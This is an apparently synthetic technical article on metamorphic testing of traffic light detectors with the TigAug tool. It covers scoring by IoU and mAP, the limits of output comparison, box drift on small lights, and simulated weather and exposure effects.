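# Metamorphic testing of traffic light detectors with synthetically altered images

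## Traffic light detectors and why their errors are hard to test for

A traffic light detector is a program that finds the position and state of each traffic light in a camera image of a road. Automated vehicles rely on these detectors at junctions, where an error can send a car through a red light. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when determining the correct output takes a lot of effort. The tester changes an input in a known way, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. For example, if the tester adds fog to a real photograph, the detector should still return the same lights. If the tester turns a red light green, the detector should report the new colour. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that alters road images in twelve such ways.

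### What a detector receives and returns

Take a colour image, 1280 pixels wide and 960 high, from a forward-facing camera at a junction. Two traffic lights hang over the road. One shows a round red lamp, the other a green arrow pointing left. The detector receives this image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and returns a short list:

| x₁ | y₁ | x₂ | y₂ | State | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
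| 700 | 310 | 730 | 352 | red | 0.94 |
| 560 | 300 | 590 | 342 | green left arrow | 0.81 |

The four coordinates define a bounding box, the rectangle around the light. Its top left corner is (x₁, y₁) and its bottom right corner is (x₂, y₂). Both boxes here are 30 pixels wide and 42 high. The confidence is the score the network gives the detection, and users normally discard boxes below some threshold. A label, the correct answer recorded by a person, has the same form without the confidence. Fan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving*, use an equivalent format with a centre point, a height, a width and a score for every possible state.

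The list does not identify which light applies to the car's own lane. In the example, the detector's output is the same for a car turning left, which may go, and a car heading straight on, which may not. Fan and colleagues identify the relevant light after detection by projecting its position from a detailed map into the image and picking the nearest box. Most traffic light datasets do not label which light applies to the car's lane, according to a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*.

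Lu and colleagues tested four detectors from three families of general-purpose object detector, all retrained on traffic lights. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and classes for every cell in a single pass through the network; the study used two versions, YOLOv5 and YOLOX. SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) also needs only one pass, but it predicts from several layers of the network at different resolutions, adjusting preset boxes. Faster R-CNN works in two steps. One network proposes regions that may contain an object, then another classifies each region and tightens the box.

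Such designs are weak at detecting small objects. Müller and Dietmayer (2018), in *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection*, trace the difficulty mainly to pooling, a step that merges neighbouring values inside the network to reduce computation and take in more context. After five rounds of pooling that each halve the resolution, a row of 1280 pixels becomes 40 values, each covering 32 pixels, which is wider than a distant traffic light. Researchers have therefore adapted the standard designs. For example, Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe an early YOLO variant with a grid of 11 by 11 cells instead of 7 by 7, trained on crops of the image so that it could find lights of 3 by 10 pixels.

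Two of the four detectors, Faster R-CNN (2015) and SSD (2016), are old for this field, while YOLO remains in use in newer versions. The main newcomer is DETR, a family of detectors built on the transformer, the network design behind large language models. Fan and colleagues list SSD, R-CNN, YOLO and DETR as the mainstream choices and regard DETR as the strongest. Their own network borrows its first stage from YOLOX and takes in three consecutive video frames, where the others take one. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) compared YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 with RT-DETR, a version of DETR fast enough for live video, and knew of no earlier attempt to use such a model on traffic lights. At least one other attempt now exists, a slimmed-down RT-DETR that *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) cites. *A 360-degree Multi-camera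 System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) applies RT-DETR to a related task. Lu and colleagues did not test a transformer, so their results give no direct evidence about DETR models.

### The LISA and Bosch images

TigAug starts from two public datasets, both recorded in California. LISA comes from drives through San Diego with a camera on the roof of the car. Pavlitska and colleagues name San Francisco, Berkeley and Chicago instead, but the dataset's description, reproduced on Dataset Ninja's catalogue page *LISA Traffic Light Dataset*, specifies San Diego. The Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, which Bosch (2017) released for work on small objects in large images, comes mainly from one long road in the San Francisco Bay Area.

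| | LISA | Bosch |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 43,007, at 1280 × 960 pixels | 13,427, at 1280 × 720 pixels |
| Labelled lights | 113,888 | 24,242 |
| States | go, go forward, go left, warning, warning left, stop, stop left | 15 labels in the training images; red, yellow, green and off in the test images |
| Typical size of a light | average height 35 to 55 pixels, depending on the state | average 11 × 24 pixels, median 9 × 19 (training images) |
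| Images kept for TigAug | 36,265, with 109,475 lights | 10,300, with 24,242 lights |

LISA has separate boxes for the lit lamp and the whole housing. The heights in the table are for the housing in the five most common states; the lamps alone average 22 to 30 pixels. The Bosch sizes are from Dataset Ninja, and box widths in that dataset range from about one pixel to 98.

Lights this small are normal. *Small, but important* (2023) sorted the labelled lights in three datasets, including Bosch, by the share of the image each one fills. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the lights filled more than 0.05 per cent of the image. In a Bosch image, that is about 460 pixels, or a box of 14 by 33 pixels.

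Traffic light states are very unevenly represented in the datasets. LISA has 46,723 housings labelled "go" and 2,669 labelled "warning", its word for yellow. In Bosch, about half of all the lights are green. The labels also contain mistakes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey that examined the annotation files of many driving datasets, shows a red arrow in LISA with no label and a round red light labelled "stop left". In Bosch, it found the same light labelled differently in neighbouring frames. Such mistakes matter more for a method that derives its expected outputs from existing labels, because they carry over to every altered version of a mislabelled image.

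### How to score a detector

A detector's box almost never matches the label to the pixel, so a tester needs a rule for when a box is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. If the detector's box has the right size but sits d pixels too far to one side of a light w pixels wide, the formula reduces to

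IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

For the 30-pixel-wide lights in the example, shifting the box 4 pixels sideways gives an IoU of 26/34, or 0.76. For a light 10 pixels wide, about the Bosch average, the same shift gives 6/14, or 0.43. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5 and its state is right. Under that rule, a 4-pixel shift is enough to make a detection wrong only for the smaller light.

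Two ratios then describe a whole set of detections. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the labelled lights that the detector found. Each depends on the confidence threshold: a lower threshold lets more boxes through, which can only raise recall and usually costs precision. Suppose a small test set has four red lights and the detector returns five boxes with the state red. In order of confidence:

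| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no (a car's tail light) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each of the three red lights the detector found adds a strip 0.25 wide and as high as the precision at that point, while the fourth, which it missed, adds nothing. AP for red is therefore 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP scores over all states. If green were the only other state and had an AP of 0.85, mAP would be 0.77. A red light reported as green lowers AP for both states, because it counts as a miss for red and a false detection for green.

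Published mAP figures are not always comparable. Polley and colleagues use a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while Lu and colleagues average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The average is much harsher on small lights, because at 0.95 a box on a 10-pixel-wide light may be off by only a quarter of a pixel. The choice of test images matters at least as much. In Polley and colleagues' experiments, most models reached an mAP of up to 0.95 on validation images, which came from the same part of the dataset as the training images. On the separate test images of LISA and Bosch, no model got above 0.65.

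### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have an easy one, such as checking that a sorted list is in order. For a traffic light detector, the oracle is ultimately a person who looks at the image and draws boxes around the lights. Without those boxes, a tester has no sign that the detector missed a red light, because it doesn't crash and only returns a shorter list of detections.

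Drawing boxes is slow, and datasets need many of them. DriveU, a German dataset, has more than 290,000 labelled lights. Pavlitska and colleagues report that its makers produced the labels partly by hand and partly with a neural network trained to find and classify traffic lights. This saves labour, but the oracle for testing one detector then depends partly on the output of another.

More money could in principle buy more labels, but the images themselves are harder to get. Lu and colleagues argue that collecting pictures across all driving environments is laborious and sometimes impossible, and the gaps in the two datasets support this. Bosch's list of difficult conditions includes roadworks, flickering lights and strong changes in exposure, but the worst weather on it is an overcast sky with light rain. The other dataset was recorded in San Diego, where snow is unlikely. Combinations of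 rare conditions are even harder to find. Yellow lights are scarce in both datasets and fog is scarcer still, so a tester who wants a few hundred yellow lights in fog could drive for a very long time. Bosch states that its dataset "is not intended to cover all cases" and is unsuitable for production use.

### Metamorphic testing

The standard illustration of metamorphic testing comes from arithmetic. Suppose someone has written a program that computes the sine function to a hundred digits, and a tester wants to check it at x = 1.234. The tester does not know the hundred digits, and if there were another program to supply them nobody would need this one. But the tester does know that

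sin(π − x) = sin x

for every x. So the tester runs the program on 1.234, runs it again on π − 1.234, and compares. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has established this without knowing the correct value of either. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule stating how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. A pair of outputs that breaks the rule is a violation.

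A violation does not show which of the two results is wrong, and both can be wrong even when they agree. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the sine relation.

A tester can use the junction image with the red light and the green arrow as the source image and add artificial fog to make an altered image. The fog does not move the traffic lights or change their colours, so the detector should return the same two boxes with the same two states. If it returns only the red light, the pair is a violation, found without photographing real fog or drawing a new box. Other transformations should change the output. If the tester repaints the red lamp as green, the detector's output should change from red to green for that light and stay the same everywhere else.

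The analogy with the sine function is imperfect because the sine equation always holds, whereas fog leaves the correct answer unchanged only while the lights remain visible through it. If the fog is so thick that no person could make out the arrow, a detector that fails to report it has not made an error, and the violation is a false alarm. This difference causes much of the difficulty in using metamorphic tests on images.

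TigAug needs images that people have already labelled, and it works out the label of each altered image from the original's. It keeps the label unchanged when it adds fog, swaps red and green in the label when it recolours a light, and updates the coordinates when it moves a light. One round of hand labelling can then cover a dozen altered versions of the same scene, which each take less than a second to make on average.

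### From numerical programs to traffic lights

T. Y. Chen proposed metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report as a way to generate new test cases from earlier ones. Testers have since used it on compilers, search engines and many other programs for which a full oracle is unavailable or impractical.

The best-known early use of metamorphic testing on driving software is DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018. They tested neural networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image, a different task from finding traffic lights. Their metamorphic relation was that a car should steer in much the same way when only the weather, lighting or lens distortion changes. Three networks that had done well in a public competition violated this relation on many altered images.

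Zhou and Sun (2019) tested software for real vehicles. They examined the part of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, that finds obstacles in the point cloud from a lidar, a laser scanner. Apollo searches only the road area, so a few stray points elsewhere should not make an obstacle on the road disappear. Zhou and Sun scattered random points outside the road area and counted the obstacles Apollo found before and after. With 10 extra points, in frames that normally held more than 100,000, Apollo found fewer obstacles in 27 of 1,000 pairs of frames. With 1,000 extra points, it found fewer in 335. Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles, so they would have missed cases where a spurious obstacle replaced a real one, and the true error rates may be higher. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error and suggested further training on altered data to fix it. Zhou and Sun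 did not test Apollo's traffic light component.

Bai and colleagues took up that task in 2021, in what Lu and colleagues believe was the first study to generate synthetic traffic light images automatically. They changed only the colour of the light. Lu and colleagues added weather, camera faults, and changes to the position, number, orientation and size of the lights, then tested all four detectors on the altered images. The detectors' mAP fell by 39.8 per cent on average.

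## What a detector's output should do when the image changes

TigAug's tests are based on two expectations, which Lu and colleagues write as equations. The detector's output should stay the same when fog is added to an image and change when a light is recoloured. Both equations check whether two lists of detections are equal, and the choice of equality check largely determines which errors a tester can find.

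### The two relations

For weather and camera transformations, Lu and colleagues expect the same output as before:

E{m[i], m[τ(i)]}, for every i in I and every τ in W or C.

For transformations of the lights themselves, they expect a changed output:

E{τ(m[i]), m[τ(i)]}, for every i in I and every τ in L.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I, i | the set of real images, and one image from it |
| m, m[i] | the detector, and the list of boxes and states it returns for i |
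| τ, τ(i) | a transformation, and the altered image it makes from i |
| W | the weather transformations: rain, snow, fog and lens flare |
| C | the camera transformations: overexposure, underexposure and motion blur |
| L | the traffic light transformations: changing colour, moving, adding, rotating and scaling |
| E | the equality test, which is true if two lists of detections agree |

Let i be the junction image with the red light and the green left arrow, and suppose the detector finds both. If τ adds fog, τ(i) is the foggy image and m[τ(i)] is the list the detector returns for it. The same-output relation holds if that list matches m[i], the list for the clear image.

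In the changed-output relation, τ repaints pixels when applied to an image and edits the entries when applied to a list of detections. TigAug's colour change swaps red and green for every light in the image, so the round light becomes green and the arrow becomes red. The tester edits the list m[i] to match and expects a green light and a red left arrow in the same two boxes. If τ moves the round light sideways by its own width of 30 pixels, the tester adds 30 to x₁ and x₂, so the expected box runs from 730 to 760 instead of 700 to 730. The relation holds if the detector's output for the altered image matches the edited list of its detections for the original image.

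Read literally, the changed-output relation gives the wrong result when the detector misses a light in the source image. Suppose m[i] contains only the arrow. The edited list then also lacks the round light, so a detector that correctly finds the recoloured light violates the relation. Lu and colleagues avoid this in practice because their tool edits the human labels, not the detector's output.

Both equations also lack a condition that the general definition of a metamorphic relation has room for. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give that definition as an implication:

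Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Here f is the program, Rᵢ is a relation between its inputs and Rₒ is a relation between its outputs. If Rᵢ is false, the rule does not apply. For fog, a careful Rᵢ would be "the second image shows the same scene in fog, and a person can still read every light". TigAug's equation covers every image and every weather transformation, with no condition on visibility. *GenMorph* (2023), which presents a tool for generating metamorphic relations automatically, defines a false positive as a pair of inputs on which the program is right both times but the relation fails. Fog thick enough to hide the lights can produce such a pair.

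### Comparing outputs or checking labels

Exact equality would be a poor choice for E, because a confidence of 0.94 in clear weather and 0.93 in fog would break the relation, as would a box one pixel wider. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019), which tests general object detectors by pasting extra objects into photographs, uses mAP to allow small differences. It uses the output on the source image as the label, so nobody has to label the images by hand. It then scores the output on the altered image against that label and requires an mAP of 100 per cent.

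Lu and colleagues use almost the same notation and also derive E from mAP, but in their experiments they instead score the detector on the source images against the human labels and on the altered images against the updated labels, then compare the two results. They do not specify how large a difference in mAP breaks the relation. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a similar test of a general object detector, in which the labelled boxes rotate or flip along with the image.

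Comparing a detector's two outputs and checking each against a label can give opposite results. The table shows the possible cases for one red light, before and after a tester adds fog. When both outputs are wrong, the comparison passes only if the two errors match.

| Output on source image | Output on altered image | Comparison of the two outputs | Check against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| right (red) | right (red) | pass | both pass |
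| right (red) | wrong (green) | violation | source passes, altered fails |
| wrong (green) | right (red) | violation | source fails, altered passes |
| wrong (green) | wrong (green) | pass | both fail |
| wrong (missed) | wrong (green) | violation | both fail |

The most serious gap in output comparison is that it misses errors the detector makes on both images. If a detector reads a red light as green in clear weather and again in fog, the outputs match and the pair passes. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (Duran, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in programs that locate the shoulders, hands and other landmarks of a person in an image. Every image in the paper's two datasets shows a person, so an empty output is always an error, but the paper's relation still holds if the program returns nothing for both the source image and the altered one.

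Cho and colleagues measured how often metamorphic tests miss errors in this way in language models. They ran about 560,000 tests on four language tasks and checked the model's output on each source input against a human label.

| | Relation holds | Relation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source output right | about 53% | about 11% |
| Source output wrong | about 27% | about 10% |

The source output was wrong in about 37 per cent of the tests, and the relation failed in only slightly more than a quarter of those. In another 11 per cent of the tests, the relation failed although the source output was right. This suggests an error on the altered input, which checking the source output against its label would have missed. The proportions for traffic lights may be quite different, and Lu and colleagues give no such breakdown.

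Output comparison can also report a violation when both outputs pass the label check. Suppose a light is 10 pixels wide, and the detector's box is 3 pixels too far left in the source image and 3 pixels too far right in the altered one. Each box has an IoU of 7/13, or 0.54, with the label, so both count as correct at a threshold of 0.5. But the two boxes are 6 pixels apart, so their IoU with each other is 4/16, or 0.25.

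Duran and colleagues ran both metamorphic tests and label checks on 835 film frames with hand-labelled landmarks. Each method found failures that the other missed, and at more lenient error thresholds the metamorphic tests found many more than the label checks did. This is partly because the metamorphic tests had more chances to find a failure. An image counted as a metamorphic failure if any one of up to 122 altered versions broke its rule, while the label check tested each image only once.

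Human judgments do not always match the result of a metamorphic relation. *AutoMT* (2025), a study of metamorphic tests for driving systems, found that they matched in 66.2 per cent of cases. In 19 per cent, people saw a violation although the relation held, and in the other 14.8 per cent, the relation failed but people saw nothing wrong. The people agreed only moderately with each other, so these figures are a rough guide to the relations' accuracy.

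A tester who has labels can combine the two approaches. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), a paper on vehicles that pool their sensor data, uses a relation that requires *correct* detections to remain when the tester inserts or deletes an object. For traffic lights, the equivalent relation would require every light the detector got right in the source image to still be right in the altered one. This relation catches only errors that appear after the transformation, so an ordinary label check is still needed to find errors present in both images. Plain output comparison remains useful for unlabelled footage.

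### What an average leaves out

TigAug's relations apply to each image separately, but its experiments compare averages over whole test sets, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a detector is right on 80 of 100 images with one light each. In fog, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong but gets 10 of the other 20 right, so it is still right on 80 images in total.

| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
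|---|---|---|---|
| Right in clear weather | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong in clear weather | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The detector scores 80 per cent both with and without fog, but it broke the same-output relation on at least 20 images. The number could be as high as 30, because the detector may have made two different errors on the images it got wrong both times. A tester who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that fog makes no difference.

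Let b be the number of images that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. The number of correct images changes by c − b, while these two groups contribute b + c violations. If the score in the example fell from 80 to 70, b would be c + 10. Since c could be anything from 0 to 20, the two groups could contribute any even number of violations from 10 to 50.

An mAP score has the same weakness, and it also depends on how the detector ranks its boxes. In the earlier example with four red lights, AP for red was 0.69, and one of the false detections was a car's tail light with a confidence of 0.70. If fog lowered that confidence to 0.55, the tail light would rank below the third correct detection, at 0.60, and AP would rise to 0.75, even though the detector would still return the same five boxes with the same states.

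Wang's requirement of 100 per cent mAP can also miss false detections, because AP ranks detections by confidence. A false detection does not lower AP if every correct detection of the same class has a higher confidence. Suppose the detector finds one red light in the source image. In the foggy version, it finds that light again and also reports, with lower confidence, a red light that does not exist. The mAP is still 100 per cent.

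Lu and colleagues show examples of several kinds of error but do not count the pairs of outputs that break a relation. The average fall in mAP they report, 39.8 per cent, is large enough to show that the detectors' outputs got worse. Small falls are harder to interpret. SSD's mAP fell by only 0.005 on underexposed Bosch images, for instance, which could mean that few outputs changed or that many changes cancelled out. Reporting b and c beside each mAP score would show which happened and would need no labels beyond those TigAug already has.

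### How far a box may drift

Lu and colleagues chose mAP partly because it tolerates small drifts in a box's position, but it tolerates very little drift for small traffic lights. Under the earlier IoU formula, a 4-pixel sideways shift reduces the IoU of an 11-by-23-pixel light, close to the Bosch average, to 7/15, or 0.47, so the light counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5. The same shift leaves a 35-by-56-pixel light, more typical of LISA, with an IoU of 31/39, or 0.79.

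The larger light passes six of the ten thresholds in TigAug's mAP, and the smaller light passes none. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) notes that a box a few pixels off can look as good to a person as it did before. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives another example, in which a 20 by 20 pixel box completely contains a 10 by 10 pixel object but has an IoU of only 0.25.

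Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, measured how small shifts in box position affect average precision on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Borji used the human-drawn boxes as the detector's output, so every class and box was correct, and then moved each box by one pixel in a random direction. The table shows how much the scores fell.

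| Score | Fall after a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|
| mAP over ten thresholds, all objects | 23.8% |
| mAP over ten thresholds, small objects | 41.7% |
| mAP over ten thresholds, large objects | 1.7% |
| AP at a threshold of 0.5, all objects | 3.8% |

With a real detector's imperfect boxes, the same shift lowered mAP for small objects by 23.1 per cent. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, and the average Bosch light covers about a quarter of that area. A transformation that moved the detector's boxes by a pixel could therefore noticeably lower mAP on Bosch even if the detector still found and classified every light correctly. Such shifts may account for some of the drop that Lu and colleagues measured, but their published scores don't show how much.

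The simplest remedy is a lower IoU threshold. In *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection*, Müller and Dietmayer counted a light as found at an IoU above 0.3 in some of their evaluations, and at that threshold the small light with the 4-pixel drift counts as detected. However, some poorly placed boxes also pass. This matters little for reading a light's colour, but it matters more in a system like Fan and colleagues', which picks the box nearest to a light's mapped position, because a drift could make the vehicle pick the neighbouring light.

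The choice of threshold can decide the result of a test. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) reports tests of CLIP, a model that links images with text. With one randomly chosen alteration per image, 42.9 per cent of the tests counted as violations at one threshold, 1.8 per cent at another and none at a third. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), which tests a robot's vision component, grades each deviation as minor, small, moderate or large and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. It recommends that domain experts set the limits, with stricter ones where safety is at stake.

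Cho and colleagues' results suggest that testing a light's state and its box separately would be a further improvement. In one of their tasks, the model chose among three fixed answers, so they could compare answers exactly, and the comparison itself caused no false alarms. In question answering, where the model could word its reply freely, they used a similarity score, and 31 per cent of the false alarms arose because the score failed to match two ways of saying "unknown". A traffic light's state is also a choice from a fixed list, so a tester can require an exact match for the state and needs a tolerance only for the box.

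### Separating drift from a misread light

Mixing boxes and states in one score also hides how dangerous an error is. Suppose a test set has two images, one with a red light and one with a green light, and each light is 11 pixels wide. The detector gets both states right but draws the red light's box 4 pixels too far to the side. AP is 0 for red and 1 for green, so mAP is 0.5.

Now suppose every box is perfect, but the detector reports the red light as green, with less confidence than it gives the real green light. AP for red is again 0. AP for green is still 1, because the false detection ranks last. The mAP is again 0.5, although a car could safely use the drifted box but might run a red light that the detector reports as green.

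Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, criticise mAP for mixing different kinds of error and offer a tool that separates them for general object detectors. It sorts errors into six types: wrong class, poor localisation, both, duplicate detections, background mistaken for an object, and missed objects. The drifted box is a localisation error because its class is right and its IoU, 0.47, lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The misread light is a classification error because its class is wrong and its IoU is at least 0.5. The tool then corrects all errors of one type, recalculates AP and records the gain. A tester could run it on TigAug's source images and then on the altered images to find out which type of error increased, but Lu and colleagues did not report this experiment.

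Bolya and colleagues' category of classification errors still includes both a red light read as green and a green light read as red. Published work on traffic lights separates these errors in several ways. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) includes a confusion matrix, a table of true states against reported ones. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) gives a separate rate for confusion between red and green, which ranged from 0.40 to 1.34 per cent across three sets of images. Those rates are for a simple colour rule applied to lights whose outlines were already known, so they don't measure missed lights.

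*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains why a safety argument may need such separate figures. The traffic light detector it discusses mostly erred by missing lights, usually distant ones. A vehicle with a map of expected lights might treat an undetected one as red, but it has no similar defence against a red light reported as green. The document therefore suggests one claim about overall performance and another about how often the detector mistakes red for green.

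Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, measured dangerous errors directly, but for a task other than detection. Their models predict from a front camera image whether the traffic signals allow the car to go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. The false-go rate is the share of "stop" cases that a model classifies as "go", and the false-stop rate is the share of "go" cases that it classifies as "stop".

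| Model | Correct | False-go | False-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 32.2% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.4% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.5% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Zou and colleagues' own model | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |

ResNet-18 was right about nine times in ten but reported "go" for almost a third of the "stop" cases. This is possible because the rates imply that only about 24 per cent of the cases were "stop". ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate overall than ViT-B/16 but made this dangerous error far more often, so a tester who ranked the two by accuracy would pick the one more likely to send a car through a red light.

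### A stricter check for each light

Researchers have already published most of the parts of a better equality test, some for other tasks. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) describes how to compare a general detector's output object by object instead of image by image. *VATLD* (2020), a visual tool for analysing traffic light detectors, shows the IoU, confidence, robustness and size of individual lights, and distinguishes lights the detector never found from those it found with low confidence. For traffic signs, *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) rates the danger of every possible confusion from 0 to 2. For example, reading a speed limit of 30 as 50 is rated 2, and reading it as 20 is rated 1.

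None of these studies combines the parts into a metamorphic test for traffic lights. The following design is an inference from them, and its tolerance and weights are only illustrations:

1. Run the detector on the source image and match its boxes to the labelled lights. Accept a box if its centre lies within half a light's width of the labelled centre.
2. Keep the lights whose state the detector got right, and report the rest as ordinary errors.
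3. Run the detector on the altered image and record whether it got each of the kept lights right, missed it or reported a wrong state. Count boxes that match no light separately.
4. Weight each change by its danger.

| Expected state in altered image | Reported state | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| red | green | 10 |
| red | none (missed) | 3 |
| green | red | 1 |
| any | correct, with the box inside the tolerance | 0 |

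Under this scheme, the 4-pixel drift of an 11-pixel-wide light adds nothing to the score because the tolerance is 5.5 pixels. Suppose two detectors each get 10 of 100 lights wrong after a transformation. One reports 10 green lights as red and scores 10. The other reports 5 green lights as red and 5 red lights as green, and scores 55. The weight for a missed red light should depend on the vehicle. It could be as low as 1 if the car treats every missing light as red, and should be much higher if the car would drive on.

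A confidence threshold can hide large drops in confidence. If the detector discards boxes below 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a missed light, while a fall from 0.94 to 0.52 is ignored. The laptop robot study treats a moderate or large change in confidence as a violation by itself. For traffic lights, a tester could record the loss of confidence alongside the change of state to find lights that the detector is close to missing.

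Dangerous errors may also be rare, so their rate is hard to measure. If a detector misread 1 in 100 red lights as green, a test with 300 red lights would produce about three such errors, too few to compare two detectors. Altered images can raise the count with little effort, but twelve versions of one photograph are not twelve independent tests, because they share the same junction, lights and any mistake in the original label.

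## Adding weather and camera effects to an image

Seven of TigAug's twelve transformations change the whole image and leave the traffic lights where they are. The label stays the same, so the value of the test depends on how well the added effect imitates a real one. Lu and colleagues chose a fixed setting or a narrow range for each effect by trial, to make the images look natural. They warn that their results may not hold at other settings.

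| Effect | Setting | Change to the pixels | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | drop size 0.1 to 0.2, speed 0.2 to 0.3 | adds layers of falling drops | drops that cover or blur a light |
| Snow | severity 2 | adds a layer of snow | flakes that cover a light |
| Fog | severity 2 | adds a pale, cloudy layer | lower visibility |
| Lens flare | a Photoshop flare layer | adds a bright flare | dazzling light in the lens |
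| Overexposure | severity 4 | raises lightness | too much light, or a faulty camera |
| Underexposure | severity 1 | lowers lightness | too little light, or a faulty camera |
| Motion blur | kernel of 15 by 15 pixels | averages neighbouring pixels | movement while the shutter is open |

### Rain, snow, fog and lens flare

The four weather effects all lay something over the photograph. In the simplest case, each new pixel is a mixture:

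new pixel = (1 − a) × old pixel + a × layer pixel.

The opacity a runs from 0, where the photograph is unchanged, to 1, where a drop or flake hides it completely.

TigAug draws rain with imgaug, a Python library for altering images. The library adds one to three layers of drops, and its developers recommend a drop size of 0.10 to 0.20 for images of around 960 by 1280 pixels, the size of a LISA image. They also recommend a higher speed for small images, because the drops otherwise look like snowflakes. This suggests that speed stretches the drops into streaks. Density is a separate parameter in the library, and the ready-made rain effect has no setting for it, although Lu and colleagues say that speed controls the rain's density.

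The library offers two versions of fog. The plain one covers the image with a layer of dense cloud and has no severity setting. The other is one of a set of filters that reproduce the "common corruptions", a standard collection of image distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to test image classifiers. These filters have a severity scale from 1 to 5, so TigAug's fog and snow at severity 2 are probably common corruptions. The code for the corruptions includes a generator of random, cloud-like patterns, and the Python library yamle has an adapted copy of this code. Neither version of the fog accounts for how far away objects in the photograph are.

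Lu and colleagues add lens flare with Adobe Photoshop, which also automatically adjusts the photograph's brightness and contrast. Real flare occurs when a strong light, such as a low sun, scatters inside the lens, so the flare's position and shape depend on where the light is. A pasted flare may not match any light in the scene. The mismatch is worst at night, and they plan to stop adding flare to night images.

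### Overexposure and underexposure

TigAug imitates a badly exposed photograph by changing each pixel's lightness in HSL, a system that describes colours by hue, saturation and lightness. Lightness is the average of the largest and smallest of a pixel's red, green and blue values, and runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

A pixel in a red lamp might have values of 240 for red, 40 for green and 30 for blue, which give it a lightness of 0.53. Raising the lightness to 0.85 without changing the hue or saturation gives about 250, 186 and 183, which is pale pink. The gap between red and green, the main sign that the lamp is red, shrinks from 200 to 64. At a lightness of 1, the gap is 0, and red and green lamps both become white.

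In a real camera, exposure affects the image before it is stored. A lit lamp is often so bright that its centre is white in the photograph. A shorter exposure would have recorded the lamp's colour, but darkening the finished photograph only turns the white centre grey. TigAug's underexposed images may therefore lack colour information that real ones would contain.

The two settings are also far apart. If severity means the same in both directions, the overexposed images differ much more from their sources than the underexposed ones. In that case, the small falls in mAP that Lu and colleagues measured for underexposure would be weak evidence of how detectors perform on really dark images.

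### A 15-pixel blur on an 11-pixel light

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. For sideways motion, a simple 15 by 15 kernel has a weight of 1/15 in each cell of its middle row and 0 everywhere else, so each new pixel is the average of 15 adjacent pixels in its row.

The average light in Bosch's training images is 11 pixels wide and 24 high. Even at the centre of such a light, only 11 of the 15 averaged pixels belong to the light, and the other 4 come from the background. At its left or right edge, only 8 belong to the light. The blur spreads the light over 25 columns (11 + 14), but its labelled box is still 11 wide.

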